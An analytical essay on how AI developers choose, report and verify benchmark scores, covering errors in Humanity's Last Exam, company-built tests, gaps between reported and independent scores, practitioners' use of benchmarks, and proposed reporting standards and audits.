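In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse published a review of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, estimating that 29% (±3.7 points) had official answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed literature. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the exam's appearances in 2025 announcements came after that review, and concluded that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity.

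The 60% is not very surprising. The exam came out in January, so about half of its first year was still to come, and new benchmarks take time to catch on. But it shows that developers didn't abandon the exam.

How the organizers chose questions made wrong official answers more likely. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they accepted a question only if leading models failed it. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the roughly 13,000 questions that models failed went on to human reviewers. A question with a wrong official answer passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. If just 3% of the 70,000 had wrong official answers and nearly all of those got through, they would make up 16% of the 13,000, and reviewers would have to catch them.

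Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so the errors FutureHouse estimated would affect at most about 5% of all questions. A later review, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), reports wrong or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), reviewers confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as correct and revised another 1,143. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected version. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 differ by about as much on the original exam, which OpenAI still included in its September 2026 announcement.

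The exam also gained prestige when Nature published it in January 2026 (University of Sydney, 2026). A developer who avoided every flawed test would have few left to use. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 168 benchmarks by an AI agent, which reported major faults in 25.7% of their tasks. Some of these reports will be wrong. On three benchmarks with known faults, only 41% to 58% of the agent's findings strictly matched a listed fault, though the lists were not always complete.

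### Coding tests in 39 later releases

*SLR-Eval* (2026), a later paper that introduces a new coding benchmark, surveys the public coding tests in 39 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI between October 2025 and October 2026. It excludes companies' internal tests but covers model cards and system cards, which Baack and colleagues did not read.

| | All benchmarks, 2025 | Public coding tests, 2025–26 |
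|---|---|---|
| Developers | 11 | 6 |
| Releases | 139 | 39 |
| Documents | Announcements | Announcements, model cards and system cards |
| Different tests | 231 | 26 |
| Used by one developer | 63.2% | 54% |
| Used in one release | 38.5% | 31% |
| Most common test | AIME 2025, in 46.8% | Terminal-Bench, in 87% |

More than half of the coding tests were each reported by only one developer, but all six developers reported Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. Those three account for 72 of the 173 appearances in the survey, so coding scores are easier to compare than the long list of tests suggests. However, the survey counts different versions of a test as one, so two Terminal-Bench scores may not come from the same tasks.

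The benchmarks that developers highlight also change quickly. LiveCodeBench, third in the 2025 ranking, appeared in only three of the 39 releases in the later survey, all from one developer. Part of the drop is because the later survey left out Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai, and LiveCodeBench was most popular among developers of open-weight models.

### Tests that developers build themselves

Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. The industry share was 52.3% for benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, and 64.5% for those of them published in 2025. Baack and colleagues see a decline in independent testing.

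The trend is less certain than the percentages suggest. The study counts authors rather than benchmarks, so a paper with a long author list has a large effect on the result. It includes roughly 2,400 authors in total, and Humanity's Last Exam alone had nearly 1,000 contributors. The study also treats SWE-bench Verified as a 2025 benchmark, though it dates from 2024.

Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they reported for their own models. About half of these (52.8%) dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks.

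A company that builds a test chooses which abilities it measures and can tune its model to them before anyone else sees the tasks. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on a mental health benchmark, describes this risk in cases where a company releases a test together with a model that ranks first on it. The paper adds that a company can have a good reason to do this, because its new model may have reached the top of the older tests or have abilities that nobody has tested before.

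BioMysteryBench shows how outsiders can check whether a developer's models have an advantage on its own benchmark. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) introduced 99 questions about real biological data, such as which organ a set of cells came from. Up to five experts tried each question, and 23 questions went unsolved. Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of those 23.

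Anthropic also reported how consistently Claude Opus 4.6 solved the questions, which makes the achievement less impressive. Each model tried every question five times. Of the ordinary questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% at least four times. Of the hard questions it solved at least once, it solved 44% at least four times and another 44% only once or twice, so many of its correct answers on the hard set were partly luck.

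Anthropic also released the tasks, so others could run them. In Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a November 2026 ranking of 30 models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 81.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came second with 79.6%. The scores are consistent with 90 tasks attempted three times each, which would make the lead four correct answers out of 270. Anthropic may still have chosen questions that suit Claude, but that can't have helped Claude much unless OpenAI's models are much better at this kind of work in general. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.37 per task, compared with $2.95 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

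SWE-bench Verified is another reason not to dismiss company-built tests. OpenAI produced it, five of the six developers in the coding survey reported scores on it, and a rival's model was scoring higher than OpenAI's when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark.

### Marketing or ordinary change?

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls benchmarks "an important lever for marketing", and the examples of o3 and Llama 4 support that. But a company not trying to mislead anyone would also change its tests over time.

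One reason is saturation, when leading models score too close to the maximum for a test to separate them. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found no MMLU scores for the four frontier models they surveyed in August 2026. Weak results are unlikely to be the reason, because the Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU but 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5.

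Developers also need new tests for new abilities. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the 2025 dataset date from that year, when developers were starting to sell models as agents. Saturation and new abilities explain why companies replace old tests, but not why the replacements differ from one company to another.

Differences in what the products are for explain some of that. The 2025 dataset includes models that generate images, audio or video, and AIME is irrelevant to those. Differences in purpose don't explain the coding survey's results, because it covers general-purpose models and a single skill, yet 14 of its 26 tests belonged to one developer.

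Baack and colleagues did not count system cards, which often have fuller tables than announcements. This omission matters most for their finding that no benchmark in the dataset addressed safety. Companies usually put safety tests in the cards, though OpenAI did show deception rates in its GPT-5 livestream. The coding survey did include the cards and still found many tests that only one developer used. Cards also vary in quality, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found considerable differences between developers in how they report chemical and biological tests.

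The labels are the best evidence for the "narrative device" reading, because neither saturation nor a new product changes what LiveCodeBench measures. But some companies publish results that undermine their own narrative, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's score on Humanity's Last Exam and xAI did in its table for Grok 4.6. Baack and colleagues also say that benchmarks serve both marketing and science, which fits the evidence better than their stronger conclusion.

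### The results that nobody published

These counts exclude tests that a company ran but did not publish. If one developer runs 60 benchmarks and publishes its best 15 scores, and another runs 15 and publishes them all, their announcements look the same in the dataset. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues warn that current practice allows developers to publish only their best results. Readers cannot tell from the public record why a score is missing. Agarwal and Jain list four possible reasons: the developer never ran the test, ran it without publishing the result, left it out for strategic reasons, or considered it irrelevant.

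*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for indirect signs that companies tuned their models to the benchmarks they reported or published only flattering scores. It estimated models' general ability twice, once from nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once and once from ten that they had never reported. Either practice should make the first estimate higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

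This is mild evidence against widespread gaming, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The comparison also counts a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had ever published a score on it. So a company could have left its new model's worst results out of an announcement, and those benchmarks would still count as reported if another launch had included them.

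## Whether independent tests confirm the reported scores

The most direct way to check a developer's score is to run the benchmark again. Epoch AI did this for eight well-known models and found no significant difference between the published scores and its own, which is the best evidence in the developers' favor. A much larger audit from June 2026 seems to contradict Epoch AI's result. It found that when several organizations had scored the same model on the same benchmark and metric, their results differed substantially about half the time.

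### Eight scores on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own tests. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
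| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column is the result of a z-test, which divides the gap by the standard error of Epoch AI's score:

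z = (published score − independent score) / standard error

For GPT-5, z is (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2, or about 0.55. By the usual 5% rule, a gap is statistically significant only if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and no model in the table comes near either threshold. If OpenAI's true score were the same as the one Epoch AI measured, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as GPT-5's about 59% of the time.

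Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores "align closely" with its own and that systematic overestimation is probably rare. It also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by taking a majority vote, which reflects well on xAI because its Grok 3 chart had relied on votes. Independent testing also supported Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the model's Arena rating came from a version that customers never received.

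Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, uses the same type of prompt for all of them, and publishes the models' full answers, so readers can check much of this work.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it tested only one model per developer, on one benchmark, and that the comparison would not reveal a systematic error in its own method. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Unlike the others, the Mistral row therefore compares two independent tests and does not show how accurately Mistral reports its own scores.

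At least one model outside the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have failed the test, because the 10-point gap between Anthropic's score and Epoch AI's gives a z of about 3.3. Different settings are a plausible cause, since Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that prompts made more difference to older models.

### How small a gap the test could detect

A comparison that finds no significant difference can still miss a real one. To be significant, the gap had to be at least 3.9 points for Grok 4, which had the smallest standard error, and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. The comparison could therefore have missed a three-point exaggeration for any model in the table. An exaggeration of that size could change the ranking of Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, whose published scores are all within two points of each other.

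Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap over all seven is 1.1 points. Epoch AI did not publish this average, which is calculated from the table. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, at least six of the seven would favor the developer about one time in 16.

The z-test is also less sensitive than it could be. Most of the standard error comes from chance in the choice of benchmark questions, but the developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so this chance affected both scores. The seven gaps have a standard deviation of about 1 point, less than the 2 to 3.2 points in the standard error column. Based on that smaller spread, the 95% interval for the average gap is about 0.2 to 2.1 points.

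Seven hand-picked models are too few to determine whether developers inflate their scores, and a 1.1-point difference is only about two questions out of 198. A small, consistent gap could arise because developers choose the prompts that best suit their models, or because Epoch AI gives no credit for a right answer in the wrong format.

An independent test can match a reported score without ruling out contamination, because a model that memorized the answers during training will score just as well when someone else asks the same questions. Independent tests of open models are also not always fully independent. Epoch AI says that hosting errors are so common that evaluators who use an outside company to run a model often have to experiment until they can reproduce a known score. Evaluators are therefore likely to look for a bug if their score is much lower than the developer's, but may stop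 looking once the scores match.

GPQA Diamond has also become less useful for such checks. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page with 96.3%, so a developer's reported score for the model could exceed that result by at most 3.7 points.

### Larger gaps in a larger comparison

*Close, But How Close?*, a March 2026 project from SPAR, a research fellowship program in AI safety, compares 194 pairs of benchmark scores, each with one from the developer and one from an independent evaluator. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points. SPAR found no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

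The method has more weaknesses than Epoch AI's. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that the project collected scores from three websites and used a language model to decide which names referred to the same model and benchmark. When details of the test settings were missing, the language model also judged whether the settings were comparable. SPAR lists serious problems in its own work, including a bias toward reasoning versions of models and arbitrary cutoffs for outliers.

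SPAR also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which cannot be right if the average is 5.0, though many individual pairs may have gaps about that small. The width of the interval implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of roughly 11 points, and SPAR says their distribution is skewed toward overreporting. A minority of very large gaps could therefore account for much of the average. The 0.2-point example comes from GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI also found small gaps.

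An average gap of 5 points does not show that developers were dishonest, because they usually know which settings suit their model, while an outside evaluator often uses one setup for every model. The outside score can also be wrong. Artificial Analysis, one of SPAR's three sources, mis-scored Llama 4 Scout by rejecting some of its answers because of their format.

### Half of the scores disagree, but half of what?

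*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from a public database that combines leaderboards, research papers and developers' own reports, so most did not come from product launches. The main findings are percentages of very different totals.

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Only one party reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
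| Scores from different parties diverged on at least one metric | 7.2% | Roughly 900 pairs with several parties |
| Scores from different organizations diverged | 51.9% | 181 groups with the same model, benchmark and metric |
| At least one basic test setting was missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Basic settings filled in, developers' records | 0.0% | 180 pairs with both kinds of record |
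| Basic settings filled in, third-party records | 16.6% | The same 180 pairs |

Most of the 98.2% are cases in which an outsider tested a model on a benchmark for which the developer had reported no score, so the figure is not the share of developers' claims that went unchecked. Of GPT-5's 213 results in the database, for example, 186 came from third parties. The last two rows are more relevant. Only 180 of the 49,865 pairs, or less than 0.4%, had both a developer's score and an independent one. The database therefore provides very little evidence about whether independent tests confirm developers' scores.

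The 51.9% refers to 94 of 181 groups. Reuel and colleagues counted scores as divergent if they differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The 7.2% uses the same threshold but is a share of roughly 900 pairs. Since only 181 groups could be compared, at least 700 of those pairs apparently had no metric on which two organizations could disagree, and they count as not divergent. The 51.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often comparable scores in the database disagree.

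Reuel and colleagues do not say how many of the 181 groups include a developer's score, so their figure is not the share of developers' claims that independent tests contradicted. In one of their examples, both scores for Meta's Llama 3.2 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro came from outside organizations. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, reported 20.9%, while the nonprofit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organizations may have tested different models.

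Such mix-ups are probably common. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of the software's name matching by hand and found it correct for 98.3% of models and 86.7% of metrics, but only 77.4% of benchmarks. They acknowledge that wrongly merging two benchmarks can create false disagreements. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. On AIME 2025, which has 30 questions, two answers make a difference of 6.7 points.

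Other disagreements are real, and the developer's figure is not always the higher one. GPT-5's scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% on LLM Stats, which collects developers' reported results, to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the database, gives an older example in which Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU in one harness and 48.8% in another.

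Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on benchmarks from HELM, an independent evaluation project, and compared the results answer by answer. On one reasoning test, the official HELM records for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, all scored as zero. The rerun produced answers, some of which earned points. Anyone who assumed the official score was correct would have concluded that the rerun's score was inflated.

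### Empty fields are not proof of secrecy

The audit's basic settings are temperature and maximum answer length. Developers' records contained neither setting for any of the 180 shared pairs, and Reuel and colleagues conclude that the reporting gap is worst when developers publish their own results. But a field may be empty either because the developer never published the setting or because the database failed to collect it.

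A record in the database may omit a setting such as temperature even if the developer disclosed it in a footnote. Batzner and colleagues designed the database to accept incomplete records because requiring every setting would have excluded most existing results. Some scores come from LLM Stats, and the description of that feed mentions scores, source links and prices but not temperature or answer length. The database's totals also depend heavily on a few large sources, including the research-paper site alphaXiv, which had supplied 71% of the results as of May 2026.

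For agent tests, the audit found that two additional fields, for the evaluation plan and the limits on a run, were empty in every case. Some evaluators publish such limits, so this also suggests that the database was not capturing them.

Missing disclosure is also a problem, and it kept Epoch AI from explaining the Claude 3.5 Sonnet gap. The audit shows that people who rely on the database cannot repeat most of the tests in it. But neither the audit nor its 0.0% figure shows how much of the missing information developers withheld.

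*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Two AI models coded each report independently and had to support every answer with a quote, which a script then checked against the report. Only 8 of the 40 reports described rerunning the competing models under one setup. The true number may be slightly higher, because an answer counted as negative if the script could not find the quote. The scores in the other reports may all be accurate, but readers cannot assume that rival models were tested under the same conditions.

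### Why GPQA scores hold up and agent scores vary

GPT-5 shows how the two sets of findings can both be right. OpenAI reported a GPQA Diamond score 1.2 points higher than Epoch AI's, but its reported score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified was about 10 points higher than the one the benchmark's maintainers measured.

Whether outsiders can confirm a reported score depends mainly on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a model only has to choose a letter, so an outsider can reproduce the procedure fairly well without knowing every setting. An agent test involves tools, many steps and limits on each run, and the harness alone can change the score by more than 10 points. A developer can therefore report an agent score accurately even if nobody else can reproduce it.

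Independent evaluators may not be trying to reproduce a developer's reported score, because a standard harness suits comparisons between models better than the developer's own. Without a description of both setups, a reader cannot tell whether a 10-point gap between the reported and independent scores comes from exaggeration, a weaker harness or a bug.

Agent tests are also the most likely to lack independent scores. Reuel and colleagues found that results from the developer alone were most common on agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Epoch AI's GPQA comparison is good evidence that developers report their results on simple question tests accurately, to within a few points, but it is much weaker evidence for the agent scores that now lead many announcements.

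## What developers and buyers need, and proposed reporting rules

Even if outsiders can reproduce a model's benchmark score, a company may not know whether to use the model. In 2024 interviews, people who work with AI models said that a bad score could rule a model out, but a good one was rarely enough to choose it. Researchers have since proposed several ways to make published scores more useful, including a reporting checklist and monthly exams with secret questions, but only some of these are in use.

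### How practitioners use benchmark scores

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States that September. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. Researchers generally accepted a better score as progress, and one said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark "won't get published". People in product and policy jobs, however, almost always wanted more evidence before they made an important decision.

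A very poor score could end a project, and one research engineer called such a result a "hammer blow". A high score did not guarantee that a company would adopt the model. One software developer had never seen anyone decide for or against a launch because of a benchmark. This account goes further than the other interviews because it implies that bad scores don't stop launches either.

Buyers can reasonably give low scores more weight than high ones if a benchmark is easier than the job or only loosely related to it. Suppose 30 of 100 models are good enough for a company's task. If 95% of those 30 and half of the other 70 pass the benchmark, a model that passes has only a 45% chance of being good enough. A model that fails has a 4% chance, so the company can safely drop it.

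Many of the product teams built their own tests because public ones did not match their work. One interviewee tested safety features against a company policy that no public benchmark covered. Another, who studied medical uses, had found that scores on multiple-choice questions poorly predicted performance in a clinic. The software developer had read through the knowledge test MMLU and found many questions irrelevant or wrong. Teams also kept their tests private to avoid contamination. One company skipped benchmarks and checked answers by hand because the improvements it wanted were too subtle for automatic scoring.

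This is a small study, and Hardy and colleagues recruited participants partly through professional contacts and referrals. Few participants had decided against using benchmarks, and only two were recorded as women. All were describing their own decisions, which people tend to present favorably. The interviews took place before most of the launches covered here.

More recently, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 10 or 12 technical evaluators, AI engineers and policy staff between February and April 2026 (their paper gives both numbers). Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could rerun a test. All the policy staff wanted to know who had reported the score, and they had little time to piece together technical details. The interviews were about reading evaluations, so they are weak evidence of how companies finally choose a model.

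Public scores are still a reasonable place to start. Ravi, who writes about evaluation on a personal website, argues that a 15-point gap on the coding test SWE-bench usually shows which model is better for coding. This fits the interviews, in which people trusted benchmarks to compare models but not to show whether a model was good enough.

### Right once or right every time

Launch figures usually show how well a model can do, but daily users also need to know how often it fails at easy things. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, which Faisal (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* as one original question and three variants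 with different wording, objects or layout.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which also had the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, scored highest for consistency, at 92.4%.

Much of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities, as in the example of Siri's five steps. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, independently of the others, has an 88.5% chance of getting four right in a row and a 54% chance of getting twenty.

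Each of the five models solved every family on the exam at least once, so they had the necessary abilities but did not use them reliably. A user who gets a wrong answer might get the right one by asking again, but has to notice the error first.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. The exam therefore overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, and it puts those five models at a disadvantage. Still, Google had little to gain from the result, since an OpenAI model came first.

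Questions about images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with image questions than with text questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, found a similar weakness. The models it tested got only 4.6% to 27.5% of the counting questions right, and 61.8% of the counting questions had no correct answer from any model. A company that wants to count stock from photographs would learn very little about a model's ability to do so from a mathematics score.

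### The same model on different days

Performance may also change after launch. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues built GardenBench, a daily benchmark, from about 100 everyday tasks, such as identifying a bird or finding a route on a transit map. Testing all 16 models costs about $50. From August 17 to 31, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and its older GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. Sol led on August 17, but GPT-5.5 led on August 23 and 26.

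These changes altered the ranking, but they don't show that either model got better or worse. With about 100 tasks, each answer is worth roughly one percentage point, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain the differences. They also ran the most expensive models less often than daily to save money. In an earlier trial, Sol's score fell slightly between July 26 and 27, and OpenAI announced changes to the model on July 29. The timing suggests a connection, but one small drop is weak evidence for it.

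GardenBench is more useful for showing what a typical launch score leaves out. It counts an answer as wrong if it takes more than five minutes, and Kimi K2.6 ran out of time on 8% of tasks. It also fails a correct answer that comes with unrequested text, which Anthropic's models often added. This rule is fair for a model whose answers go straight into other software, though harsh for a chatbot. The results also include the cost per test. Claude Fable 5 was the most expensive model but less accurate than either OpenAI model.

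### A checklist, a database, an exam and an auditor

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a reporting checklist developed with advice from 23 experts. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of it would suit a coding test too. Developers should report the number of questions, the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty, a comparison with human performance, and what result would have changed their conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer shows it to an independent organization, which confirms in the report that it has seen the detail. A three-page template is meant to save time.

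*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM's criteria. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven by none. No report included a sample question or fully explained how the developer had prompted the model and what tools the model had. Detail varied even within OpenAI's report, which at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but 8 of 22 for another.

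The three graders had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might grade some items differently. The reports also came out before the checklist, so the developers had not ignored it.

The version of a test can affect whether a new model appears better than an older one. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Those scores suggest no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

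Evaluation Cards, the database that Reuel and colleagues used to audit about 102,000 results, requires almost no work from developers. Software collects existing scores and benchmark descriptions, then flags missing settings and conflicting results. Technical readers see the missing fields, while other readers see a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The database gives no grades. It can't supply a setting that nobody published, but a developer completing the STREAM template would have to report it.

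Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, want AI models to sit exams more like those for students. Under their proposal, PeerBench, a network of test writers works in rounds of about a month:

1. Each writer drafts secret questions and publishes a code calculated from them, which would no longer match if anyone changed the questions.
2. The writer puts the questions to every model registered for that subject and records the answers.
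3. A public random process selects some of the questions for release, and other writers rerun them to check the results.
4. At the end of the round, the writers publish all the questions and never use them again.

Under PeerBench, question writers put up money that they can lose for cheating. Companies can't hide a bad result once they have entered, but they can choose which subjects to enter. A model is eligible only if it was released before the writers draft the questions, so PeerBench could not supply a score for launch day.

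Under another proposal, a company would give an outside auditor access to a nearly final model at least a week before release and list the benchmarks it wants to report. The auditor would run them under a common setup and, if the company asked, under the company's own setup, then publish all the scores at launch. ARC Prize already does something similar for ARC-AGI-3. Such an audit would have exposed the main problem with xAI's Grok 3 chart, because a common setup would have given every model the same number of attempts.

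The auditor would have to make sure that the tested model was the one customers received, because with o3 and Llama 4 Maverick it was not. The proposal also lets the company choose the benchmarks, so the company could still report selectively unless the auditor added its own benchmarks.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Who checks | Main costs | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Report up to 23 details per test | Readers, or an independent organization for sensitive details | Staff time before launch | Researchers have graded three reports with it |
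| Evaluation Cards | Nothing new | Software | Maintaining the database | Running, with public data |
| PeerBench | Register a released model | Other test writers | New questions and computing every round | Prototype |
| Outside auditors | Submit the model a week before launch | The auditor | Expert staff, computing and time | Some safety tests before launch; ARC-AGI-3 |

### Secrecy, money and time

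Keeping questions secret protects a test from contamination but makes its mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath's many faulty problems only after more than a year and a half. PeerBench publishes questions once they are retired, which lets outsiders find errors, but only after the scores have come out. Its secrecy also depends on the companies not keeping the questions, which the test writers must send to the companies' own servers.

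A compromise is to publish a description of how a test works and one sample question, and keep the rest private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), similarly recommends that evaluators report uncertainty and limitations but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

A large company such as OpenAI can afford the computing for an audit. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a project that spent $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, or about $500 per combination. At that rate, an auditor could test one model on ten benchmarks under two setups for about $10,000. The same paper also cites an estimate that the cost of testing leading models grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. By that estimate, the same audit would cost $30,000 to $180,000 a year later. Costs at that level could exclude a university team, and expert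 staff would cost extra. Wohnig and colleagues suggest covering PeerBench's costs with modest fees from developers and public money for academic teams.

Delay is a more serious objection to outside testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a month of testing could take up half the time before a model's successor arrives. A buyer planning to use a model for a year can wait for the result, but the press will report the company's own number on the first day. One week of testing is easier to fit into a release schedule, though developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch. After a late change, the auditor would have to repeat the tests or say that the scores belong to an earlier version.

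Auditors may also come to depend on the companies they test. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, warns that people will suspect evaluators of collaboration if their results appear in AI companies' publicity. The dispute over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath shows how damaging such suspicion can be even without evidence of cheating. Supporters of outside auditors want them to be funded by companies, governments and donors, with no dominant funder and no company representatives on the board. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that auditors also report the context of their work. McCaslin and colleagues say this includes limits on the auditor's resources and access, and whether the audit was independently reviewed.

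The simplest objection is that developers won't fill in the forms. Reuel and colleagues note that checklists have often gone unused because they duplicate work developers already do for system cards, and designed Evaluation Cards to avoid this. But only the developer has the information that readers most often lack. Large customers could change developers' incentives by refusing to buy a model without an outside test.

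The European car safety program Euro NCAP is an encouraging precedent. When it began in 1997, carmakers attacked it and said no car could earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it within months. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. AI models are harder to rate because a programmer and a hospital need different things from the same model, whereas a crash test measures roughly what most car buyers care about.

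### A launch claim with its conditions

Companies could improve their launch figures now, without waiting for a standard or an auditor. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". With the main conditions, the claim would still be short:

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 unpublished ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. The model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features and 62.7% in the standard setup. Each figure is the best result from six effort settings.

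This version is 36 words long. A presenter could say the first sentence aloud and show the other two under the chart. It drops the word "saturates" because that is true of only one setup. The cost of each run and the results at the other settings can go in a linked table, where developers will look for them.
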